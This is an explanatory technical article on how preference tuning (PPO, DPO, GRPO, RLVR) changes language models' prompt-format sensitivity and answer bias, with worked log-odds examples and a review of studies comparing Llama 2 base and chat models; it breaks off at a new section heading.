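# How PPO, DPO and related tuning change a language model's sensitivity to prompt format

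## Background: prompt formats, answer bias and the tuning methods

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It produces an answer by picking tokens one after another. These probabilities depend on every character of the prompt, so a change that a reader would ignore, such as a dash in place of a colon, can change the answer. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. A related fault is a tendency towards one answer, such as "A" or "yes", whatever the question.

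Most chat models receive further training after they learn to predict text, and part of that training makes some answers more likely than others. This could make a model less sensitive to prompt format, or it could just replace one answer bias with another. Telling these outcomes apart depends on how researchers measure format sensitivity and answer bias, and on what each training method optimises.

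### One question in three formats

Here is a multiple-choice question in an ordinary layout:

```
Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?
Answers:
A. chickens
B. dogs
C. frogs
D. turtles
Answer:
```

The same question fits on one line, with other labels, capitals and separators:

```
QUESTION: Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs? || OPTIONS: (i) chickens (ii) dogs (iii) frogs (iv) turtles || ANSWER:
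```

It also survives new wording, a reversed list and a request to reason:

```
Three of the four animals below lay eggs. Think step by step,
then name the one that does not.
(A) turtles
(B) frogs
(C) dogs
(D) chickens
```

The correct answer is "Dogs" each time, but its label changes from B to ii to C. The prompt format is the layout and wording that can change while the question stays the same. The request to reason also changes the prompting scheme, which is whether the prompt asks for only the answer, includes worked examples, or asks for step-by-step reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning has more text to condition on when it reaches the answer, so a resulting change in accuracy is easier to understand than one caused by changing a bracket.

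The question comes from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, a model correctly picks B, then switches to A after template changes such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS".

### Measures of format sensitivity

Format sensitivity is how much a model's answers, or its accuracy, change when the same questions are asked in different formats. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the resulting numbers are not interchangeable.

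The simplest is the gap between the best format and the worst, which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, call the spread. If $m(p_i, D)$ is the accuracy on dataset $D$ under format $p_i$, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D).$$

They kept the wording fixed and varied only separators, spacing, capitalization and the style of the item labels, within combinations that a person might plausibly type. Testing more formats can widen the measured spread but never narrow it, so they treat their main results, which use ten formats per task, as a lower bound.

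Individual answers can also change without changing overall accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right under each of two formats, but only 40 of those are the same questions. The spread is zero, but 40 questions have switched between right and wrong. A flip rate detects these changes. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, use a fluctuation rate, the share of questions on which two versions of the prompt yield different answers. Qin and colleagues also compute output consistency, the share on which every template yields the same prediction.

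Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, introduced a sensitivity gap for option order. They used the answer key to reorder each question's options, once to get the highest accuracy they could and once to get the lowest, and took the difference. This measure is extreme. For example, a model that always picked the first option would score 100% and 0%, although its accuracy on random shufflings of a long test would stay close to chance. The figure for a given model is usually much smaller when a study applies a few fixed orders to the whole test and reports how much accuracy varies among them.

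The early figures were large. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points over 53 tasks and a maximum of 76 points, on the base model LLaMA-2-13B. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found order gaps from about 13 points (GPT-4) to about 75 (InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model). In *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), Mehta put questions from seven tests into five "wrappers" (instructions about the form of the output) and found an average accuracy range of 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points for Phi-4.

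I would not read that last number as 76 points of lost knowledge.

Under the wrapper that required JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 opened 85.3% of its outputs with a code fence. The answer extractor, which finds the final answer in the text, could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy fell to 0.7%. Mehta also capped outputs at 24 tokens, which leaves little room under the wrapper that required reasoning first. Sclar and colleagues avoided these problems in their main figures by comparing the probabilities of the valid options instead of parsing replies. Mehta's four models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the range is weak evidence about the newest systems.

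Tuned models can still be sensitive to changes in the prompt. The literature review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

Sclar and colleagues also found that a format that suits one model may not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% probability that a different format would reverse their order by at least 2 points. A base model and its tuned version, tested in a single shared format, may therefore differ only because the format suits one better than the other.

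### Answer bias and discrimination

Answer bias is a tendency to give a particular answer, letter or position regardless of the question's content. Comparing how often a model gives an answer with how often that answer is correct reveals the bias. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Wei and colleagues found that A was correct for 23% of the questions, but the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model picked A for 57% and never picked D.

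Since A is also the first option, that figure doesn't show whether the model favours the letter or the position. Wei and colleagues tested these separately by swapping the labels while the option texts stayed in place, and by reversing the list while each text kept its label. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, the 7B model's answers changed in 4% of cases under the label swap and 97% under the reversal, as expected of a model that picks by position. The 13B model of the same family changed its answers in 89% of cases under the label swap and 4% under the reversal, so it was picking by letter. Both scored a little under 50%, about what guessing would give. In cases like these, answer bias accounts for nearly all of the format sensitivity, because the model keeps picking the same letter or position while the format changes which text appears there.

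Discrimination is how well a model's answers separate cases whose correct answers differ, apart from its answer bias. For yes/no questions, a simple measure is the rate of "yes" answers when "yes" is correct minus the rate when "no" is correct. Accuracy depends on both discrimination and bias. Suppose the correct answer is "no" for 80 of 100 questions and "yes" for the other 20. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time regardless of the question gets, on average, 18 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 right, for an accuracy of 26%. If tuning lowers its rate of "yes" to 50%, still regardless of the question, it gets 10 and 40 right on average. Its accuracy rises to 50%, but its discrimination remains zero.

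| Model | "Yes" where "yes" is right | "Yes" where "no" is right | Discrimination | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "yes" | 90% | 90% | 0 | 26 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Some discrimination | 70% | 45% | 25 points | 58 |
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 80 |

The model with some discrimination answers "yes" 50 times in 100, as the coin flip does, but gets 8 more answers right because it can partly distinguish the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. The model that always answers "no" gets 22 more right than the discriminating model, although its answer never depends on the question.

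Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that option order matters mostly when a model is nearly undecided between its top two or three options, and they found larger gaps on tests with higher error rates. If they are right, a model that learns more will change its answer less often when the options are reordered, even if its bias towards a position is as strong as before.

### The usual order of training

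Developers begin with a base model, which they have trained only to predict text. They then train it to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, they use preference tuning, which trains the model on judgements of which of two responses is better, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. Many developers use both.

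In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, whose training method later work followed. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example responses, trained a reward model on human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

Chat models expect a chat template, the fixed markers and system text around each message, but a base model may never have seen those markers. In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) had to train representations for two new markers before they could start SFT. A comparison between a base model and a chat model therefore reflects several changes, of which preference tuning is only one.

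### PPO with a reward model

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) needs a number to maximise, and human judgements arrive as comparisons. The reward model converts them. Given a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$, the developers train a network $r_\phi$ to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises above the other's.

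The language model then trains against this score. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ is its weights, $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the model's own responses to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger $\beta$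 keeps the tuned model closer to the reference. A prompt's format is part of $x$, so the average covers only the formats that $D$ contains.

PPO is the procedure for climbing this objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, one round goes like this. The model samples responses, the reward model scores them, and the penalty comes off the score. A second network, the value model, estimates what score to expect, and the advantage $A_t$ of a token measures how much better things went than that estimate. The update then maximises

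$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage earns nothing more once it is 1.2 times as likely as before.

Besides clipping the change in each round, PPO uses the $\beta$ penalty to restrain the policy's total distance from the reference over the whole run. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports runs with a light penalty, setting $\beta$ to 0.05, or to 0.0325 with larger reward models.

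### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution: the best model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model itself,

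$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

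The symbols keep their meanings, except that $D$ is now a fixed set of triples: a prompt, its preferred response and its dispreferred response. Each fraction compares the model in training with the reference on one response. At the start both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the preferred response then doubles in probability and the other halves, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$ and to about 0.36 with $\beta = 0.6$. The loss has no visible penalty term, but $\beta$ still acts as a restraint, because at a larger $\beta$ a smaller departure from the reference reduces the loss by the same amount. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$ and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

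The pairs can also be built without human judges. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović made some from multiple-choice tests, with the correct answer as $y_w$ and a random wrong option as $y_l$. For the question about eggs, "dogs" would be the preferred response and "frogs" might be the rejected one.

### GRPO and RLVR

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is similar to PPO but has no value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 responses are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and only the penalty contributes to the update from that prompt. The textbook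 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dropping the value model saves memory, and that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO.

RLVR refers to the source of the reward and can be used with different algorithms. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO with a verifier that assigns a reward of 1 if a response's answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. RLVR and GRPO are often used together, but GRPO can also be used for preference tuning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with bringing the model closer to human preferences.

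Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) differs from preference tuning in what it rewards. A verifier typically checks only the final answer, while a reward model trained on human comparisons scores the whole response, including its tone, length and layout. The two rewards can therefore shift a model's format habits in different directions even under the same algorithm, so results from RLVR may not hold for preference tuning.

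## What the PPO and DPO objectives imply for prompt format

PPO-based preference tuning and DPO share an objective that has an exact solution. A model trained to that solution would keep its format bias, but the bias would affect its answers less as the reward for the right answer grew. This helps only in formats where tuning favours the right answer, and real training can stop far from the optimum.

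### The ideal solution in log-odds

Written out, the solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The exponential comes from the logarithm inside the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) fixes one prompt and sets the derivative of the penalised objective to zero, which gives

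$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to that prompt. Now take a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $b$, and subtract one equation from the other. The constant cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}.$$

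The tuned log-odds are therefore the reference log-odds plus a margin equal to the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If two formats of a question have the same margin, tuning does not change the gap between their log-odds.

Margins can be large even when the preference behind them is weak. Both methods assume that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$ (the Bradley–Terry model). With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 3 requires a reward difference of only 0.3, at which judges pick the right answer 57% of the time.

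### A worked example with two formats

The following numbers are calculated from the formula, not measured. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the reference model's log-odds for the right one are +1 in the first format and −1 in the second. Its probabilities for the right answer are then 73% and 27%, a spread of 46 points. The table shows what happens when tuning adds a margin of 3 in the first format and various margins in the second.

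| Margin in the second format | Right answer, first format | Right answer, second format | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 3 (same as the first) | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 25 points |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 48 points |
| 0 | 98% | 27% | 71 points |

With a margin of 3 in both formats, the log-odds become +4 and +2. They are still 2 apart, but the same log-odds gap changes probability less near 100%, so the spread in probability falls to 10 percentage points.

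The same arithmetic applies to a bias towards a letter. Suppose a model picks A over B 73% of the time, regardless of which is right. Its log-odds for the right answer are +1 when that answer is A and −1 when it is B. If training adds a margin of 3 to the log-odds of the right answer, the model picks A 98% of the time when A is right and 12% of the time when B is right. The gap between those two rates has grown from 0 to 86 points, but the bias towards A is unchanged in log-odds.

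An equal margin can also increase the spread. On a harder question with reference log-odds of −3 and −5, the right answer has probabilities of about 5% and 1%, a spread of 4 points. A margin of 4 moves the log-odds to +1 and −1, and the spread grows to 46 points even though the model has improved in both formats. A rise in spread after tuning therefore does not by itself show that tuning worsened the model's format bias.

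These figures are all for a model that samples its answer. A model that always gives the more likely answer would start out right in the first format and wrong in the second, and a margin of 3 would make it right in both.

### Formats outside the training data

Suppose the developers train only on the first format, and a margin of 1 carries over to the second. The spread is then slightly wider than before tuning, although the untrained format has improved by 23 points. In this example, a little over a third of the trained margin must carry over for the spread to become narrower than it was before tuning.

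Neither objective determines how much of what a model learns in one format carries over to another. A proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) treats the penalised objective as an average of separate problems, one per prompt, each with its own solution, and two formats of the same question count as different prompts. The DPO loss is likewise a sum over pairs, each attached to one prompt, with no term that compares answers across prompts. If a format never occurs in training, the model can do anything in that format without changing the value of the objective.

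Transfer happens anyway because the same weights process every prompt. An update that makes "dogs" more likely in one layout will usually change its probability in another. If the model stored a separate answer table for each prompt, the margin in the second format would be 0 and the spread would be 71 points. Experiments that train on some formats and test on others can measure how close a real model comes to either extreme.

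The two methods offer different ways to cover more formats. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, point out that PPO can train on prompts that have no preference pairs. Developers could therefore add prompts in new layouts and have the reward model score the responses, while for DPO they would have to build preference pairs in those layouts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DPO as performing poorly on prompts unlike its training data, and credits explicit reward models with generalizing preferences to new data. This is only indirect evidence about layout, because it concerns unfamiliar prompts in general. Any advantage for PPO would also depend on the reward model being consistent across formats.

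### Rewards and preference data with a bias of their own

So far the reward has depended only on whether the answer is right. Suppose the reward model also gives the letter A an extra 0.2 on every question. With $\beta = 0.1$, this adds 2 to the log-odds of A. For the model that already leans towards A by 1, a margin of 3 for correctness now gives the right answer a probability of 99.8% when it is A and 50% when it is B, a spread of 50 points instead of 10.

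The new bias could also favor B. A bonus of 0.1 for B would cancel the model's lean towards A, and the right answer would have a probability of 95% under either letter. The spread would be zero, but only because the two opposing biases happened to be the same size.

A quirk in a reward model changes the optimal policy only if it favours one response over another to the same prompt, as higher scores for "A", bullet points or long answers do. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, a reward model that lowers the score of every response by the same amount when the prompt is in capitals has no effect on that policy.

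DPO can learn the same biases from its pairs. Suppose judges compare responses of equal quality and choose the one labelled A 75% of the time. The best-fitting reward difference is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal solution shifts the log-odds towards A by 11. Training would rarely get that far, but a small $\beta$ can turn a modest imbalance in the data into an almost fixed answer.

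### DPO and PPO on responses outside the pairs

The log-odds formula covers only two given answers. A language model can also write a third answer, or write the right answer in a layout that an extractor cannot parse. The theoretical difference between DPO and PPO concerns these other outputs.

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose both probabilities start at 0.40. If the preferred response rises to 0.73 and the rejected one falls to 0.073, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ drops from 0.69 to 0.58. The loss drops by the same amount if the two probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.004, which leaves more than 95% of the probability on responses that appear in no preference pair. For example, if "dogs" is preferred to "frogs", that probability could go to "turtles".

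Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach. Their counterexample has three responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a single preference pair in which the first response beats the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. RL with a penalty for moving away from the reference model cannot produce this policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by some factor, and the third response's reference probability is zero.

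That counterexample is weaker than it looks, because *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO training also keeps a response's probability at zero if its reference probability is zero. Ordinary language models also give every response a nonzero probability. Any such policy $\pi$ is the optimal penalised-RL solution for the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so each DPO solution is also a penalised-RL solution for some reward that fits the pairs equally well. The two methods therefore have the same set of solutions, and what matters is which solution training finds.

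PPO has an advantage in that search because it samples responses outside the pairs and applies the penalty to them. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks on 8 prompts and 8 responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the penalty.

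*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) explains that as DPO pushes the rejected response toward zero probability, the gradient on it becomes far larger than the gradient on the preferred one. Training then mostly suppresses the rejected response and may also make similar text less likely. In the paper's toy model of 4 prompts and 10 responses, the preferred responses first gained probability, then lost it to responses that were in no pair. The effect was mild when the model was already likely to produce both responses in each pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an actual training run, in which the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell steadily.

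A recent review, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), advises against DPO when the preference pairs cover the possible answers poorly. With such pairs, DPO can improve the log-odds between two options in every prompt layout and still lower measured accuracy, if the probability moves to replies that are wrong or unreadable.

### Where real training departs from the formula

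Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that even the ideal solution prefers the wrong answer whenever the reference model's log-odds against the right answer exceed the margin. In the example above, a margin of 1 in the second format only brings the model to a tie between the right and wrong answers.

They also claim that DPO and penalised RL then optimise different objectives. Whether this is true seems to depend on how the pairs are labelled. If judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities and there are enough of them, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the log-odds in the formula, whichever answer those favour. But if every comparison of a given pair has the same winner, the loss keeps falling as the log-odds grow, without reaching a minimum. The final log-odds then depend on when training stops and how the other pairs change the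 shared weights.

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can stall before it corrects a strong bias, because the weight on a preference pair shrinks as the model improves relative to the reference, even if the model still prefers the wrong answer. Stalling is a more serious concern at large $\beta$. The weight always starts at 0.5. If the model's log-probability margin for the right answer over the wrong one rises from −5 to 0, the weight falls only to 0.38 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but to 0.05 when $\beta$ is 0.6.

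The formula also assumes a model flexible enough to match the ideal probabilities for every prompt at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that without this flexibility, even with unlimited preference data, the relative number of comparisons for each pair can decide whether DPO moves the model in the desired direction, the opposite direction or not at all. If the same holds across layouts, a format that supplies most of the pairs could determine the result for the other formats.

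RLVR fits the formula only in part. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO with the penalty but without clipping. In each round, the ideal log-odds of success on a prompt are the reference log-odds plus roughly

$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $p$ is the success rate on that prompt in the previous round. The margin is $2/\beta$ at a success rate of 50% and about $4.6/\beta$ at 95%. Two formats with different success rates can therefore receive different margins from the same verifier, so their log-odds gap need not stay constant.

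Many RLVR runs drop the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that a right-or-wrong reward then has no unique optimum, because every policy that is always right scores the same. A very small penalty picks out one of these policies, the base model restricted to its correct responses, which would keep the base model's mix of layouts among those responses. But a real model may be unable to match that target exactly. In Dymetman's example with three correct responses, one policy is right 93% of the time and keeps roughly the original mix, while another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one response. When $\beta$ is small enough, the objective favours the second policy. If the three responses were the same answer in three layouts, the model would have largely settled on one layout without learning anything about the question.

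With step-by-step answers, $y$ is the whole response, and many responses end in the same final answer. If the reward depends only on that answer, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the same for all of them, so summing their probabilities gives the same log-odds formula for the final answer. If the reward also depends on the length or style of the reasoning, the factor varies from response to response. The margin for an answer then depends on the kind of reasoning the reference model tends to write before it, and a change of prompt format can alter that reasoning even when the reward for a correct answer stays the same.

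## Released base models compared with their tuned versions

The simplest way to study tuning in real models is to give the same questions, in different formats, to a base model and the chat model its developers made from it. Anyone can do this with published weights. The results conflict, even for the same six Llama 2 models.

### Survey wording and typos in Llama 2

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested whether language models react to the wording of survey questions as people do (*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, 2023). The models date from 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

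Tjuatja and colleagues took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and changed them in ways known to bias people. For example, people are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden, and they tend to agree with a question that begins "Wouldn't you agree that". The researchers also added misspellings that do not affect people's answers. They put random wrong letters in some words, swapped two letters in each longer word, or shuffled all the inner letters of those longer words.

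Tjuatja and colleagues compared Llama 2 at three sizes with the matching chat models. The chat models had been trained with instruction tuning (SFT on instructions paired with responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. Every model got the same plain prompt, without a chat template. The researchers sampled 50 one-letter answers for each version of a question, computed how far the share of the relevant answers moved between versions, and averaged this over the questions. A positive number means the answers shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

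| Change to the question | Base 7B / 13B / 70B | Chat 7B / 13B / 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Leading wording | 1.9 / −11.9 / 7.3 | 1.1 / 1.9 / 11.1 |
| "Forbid" instead of "not allow" | −60.4 / −55.1 / −42.2 | −7.1 / −7.3 / 4.0 |
| Options in reverse order | 24.9 / 45.8 / 5.1 | −9.8 / −9.3 / −0.5 |
| "Don't know" added | 4.3 / 4.1 / 2.4 | −1.3 / −0.2 / 1.6 |
| Middle option added or removed | 1.1 / −3.5 / 12.2 | 20.1 / 21.3 / 26.5 |

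The units seem to be percentage points, since some values exceed 50, the number of samples per question. In the base models, 14 of the 15 shifts are statistically significant, compared with 7 of 15 in the chat models. Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes models less sensitive to these changes, except to the middle option.

The largest numbers in the table may have little to do with wording. The score for "forbid" is the share of "No" answers (option B) when the question asks about allowing something, minus the share of "Yes" answers (option A) when it asks about forbidding it. A model that always picks A would score −100. The base models' scores of −42 to −60 suggest a milder bias towards A, or towards "Yes". Their effects were also larger on questions where they were more certain of their answer, as a fixed bias would produce. If so, the chat models' scores near zero mean that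 tuning weakened an answer bias, and they are weak evidence of how sensitive either kind of model is to wording.

The chat models reacted more than the base models to damaged spelling. Among settings where the damage significantly affected both models of a pair, the paper reports that the effect was larger in the chat model in 23 of 29, and 81% larger on average. Counting from the paper's results table gives 17 of 20. Six of those 20 are three results listed twice, because two of the tests use the same questions. None of the 20 comes from the 70B pair, so the finding concerns the two smaller sizes, where some of the differences are large. On the allow/forbid questions, for example, shuffling the inner letters of words moved the 7B base model's answers by about 10 points and the 7B chat model's by about 25.

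Tjuatja and colleagues attribute these differences to RLHF because they saw no clear effect of instruction tuning alone. Their evidence includes Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B with instruction tuning but no RLHF. Yet Solar's score for "forbid" is 6.8, close to the chat model's 4.0 and far from the base model's −42.2. With the duplicates left out, spelling errors had a significant effect in 3 of 12 settings for Solar, 3 of 12 for the 70B chat model and 1 of 12 for the base model. On these numbers, instruction tuning could account for most of the change at 70B.

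### A measure built from interactions between words

Qin and colleagues found in 2026 that instruct and chat models are less sensitive than their base models. Their measure starts from the log-odds of the correct answer, $v$. They hide some of the words in the question and its options, replace them with a blank token, and record $v$ again. They do this for every possible combination of hidden words. The interaction effect of a set of words $S$ is then

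$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'}),$$

where $x_{S'}$ is the input with only the words in $S'$ visible. For two words, this is $v$ with both visible, minus $v$ with each one alone, plus $v$ with neither. The paper's example is the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner. The two words together have a meaning that neither has alone, so their joint effect should be large. The full method also includes "or" interactions, where any one word of the set is enough.

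Qin and colleagues compute these effects under two prompt templates. They rescale them so that the largest has size 1, and keep those above 0.1 under either template. For each one they calculate

$$\frac{|I_S - \hat{I}_S|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|I_S| + |\hat{I}_S|\right)},$$

where $I_S$ and $\hat{I}_S$ are the rescaled effects under the two templates. The model's score is the average over effects, pairs of templates and questions. An effect that stays the same contributes 0, and one that changes sign contributes 2, the maximum. In the question about eggs, a change of template moved the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" from 0.62 to 0.61, which contributes about 0.03. The joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, which contributes 2.

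The five templates differ only in details such as capitals, a doubled colon, or "A)" for "A.". On ARC, the tuned model has the lower score in 14 of the 15 pairs that the paper lists. The exception is OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The score falls by 0.03, 0.09 and 0.07 in the three Llama 2 pairs, from the smallest model to the largest, and by more in Llama-3-8B, from 1.66 to 1.47.

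The tuned versions consistently score lower, but the differences are small. The average drop across the 15 pairs is 0.09, from a base average of about 1.65. The 70B Llama 2 base model scores 0.21 lower than the 7B base model, a difference more than twice as large. Even the steadiest of the 50 models in the study, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores 1.27.

Tuning mainly stabilized interactions among a few words, while those involving more than two thirds of the words barely changed. Qin and colleagues suggest that tuned models have learned the template's purpose and can focus on the question. Consistent with this explanation, adding a single worked example to the prompt also lowered the score in every model they tested. They credit SFT with the difference between base and tuned models, but the Llama 2 chat models also had RLHF, so their data cannot show which stage was responsible.

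### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include the same three Llama 2 pairs, so the choice of models cannot explain the disagreement. The studies differ in their prompt changes, measurements and questions.

Whether tuned models are more or less sensitive than base models can depend on how the prompt is changed. In Tjuatja and colleagues' survey data, the chat models react less than the base models to most changes of wording but more to misspellings, by the same measure. Qin and colleagues also tested paraphrases and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks, and again found the tuned models steadier. The two studies therefore roughly agree about rewording. They do not directly conflict on other changes, since Qin and colleagues did not test typos and Tjuatja and colleagues did not test capitals or separators.

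Which of two models is steadier can depend on the edit, even when the edits are trivial. In tests by Qin and colleagues, OLMo-7B-Instruct was steadier than Llama-2-13B-chat when capitalization changed (1.46 against 1.52, where lower is steadier), but less steady when symbols such as a second colon were added (1.50 against 1.43).

Which model appears steadier depends partly on the measure. Qin and colleagues also compared models' hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next token, under different templates. By cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, the base model is steadier in 8 of the 15 pairs, including Llama 2 at 13B and 70B. They reject this measure as too coarse, because a small shift in the hidden state can change an answer while a large one may not. The objection is fair, but the interaction score has a similar weakness,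 since 60% to 80% of the important interactions in the cases they examined were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

The interaction score and the survey measure can also disagree when tuning makes a model more confident. Suppose tuning only tripled every log-odds. The interaction score would not change, because Qin and colleagues rescale the effects, but the shift in the survey measure could nearly double. For example, if a typo moved an answer's log-odds from +1 to −1 before tuning, the answer's share of the samples would fall from 73% to 27%, a shift of 46 points. After tuning, the same typo would move the log-odds from +3 to −3, and the share would fall from 95% to 5%, a shift of 90 points. I don't know whether this happened in Llama 2, but it would produce a disagreement of this kind.

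Tjuatja and colleagues also average shifts with their signs, so opposite movements cancel, and a typo that scrambled the answers without favouring any of them would score close to zero. The larger effects they found in chat models therefore mean that typos pushed the answers in a consistent direction, perhaps towards a default answer.

The kind of change to the prompt seems more likely to be the main cause, because a typo damages the question's words and a doubled colon does not. Testing both changes on the same questions and counting how many answers flip would check this directly.

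### A new bias in two-player games

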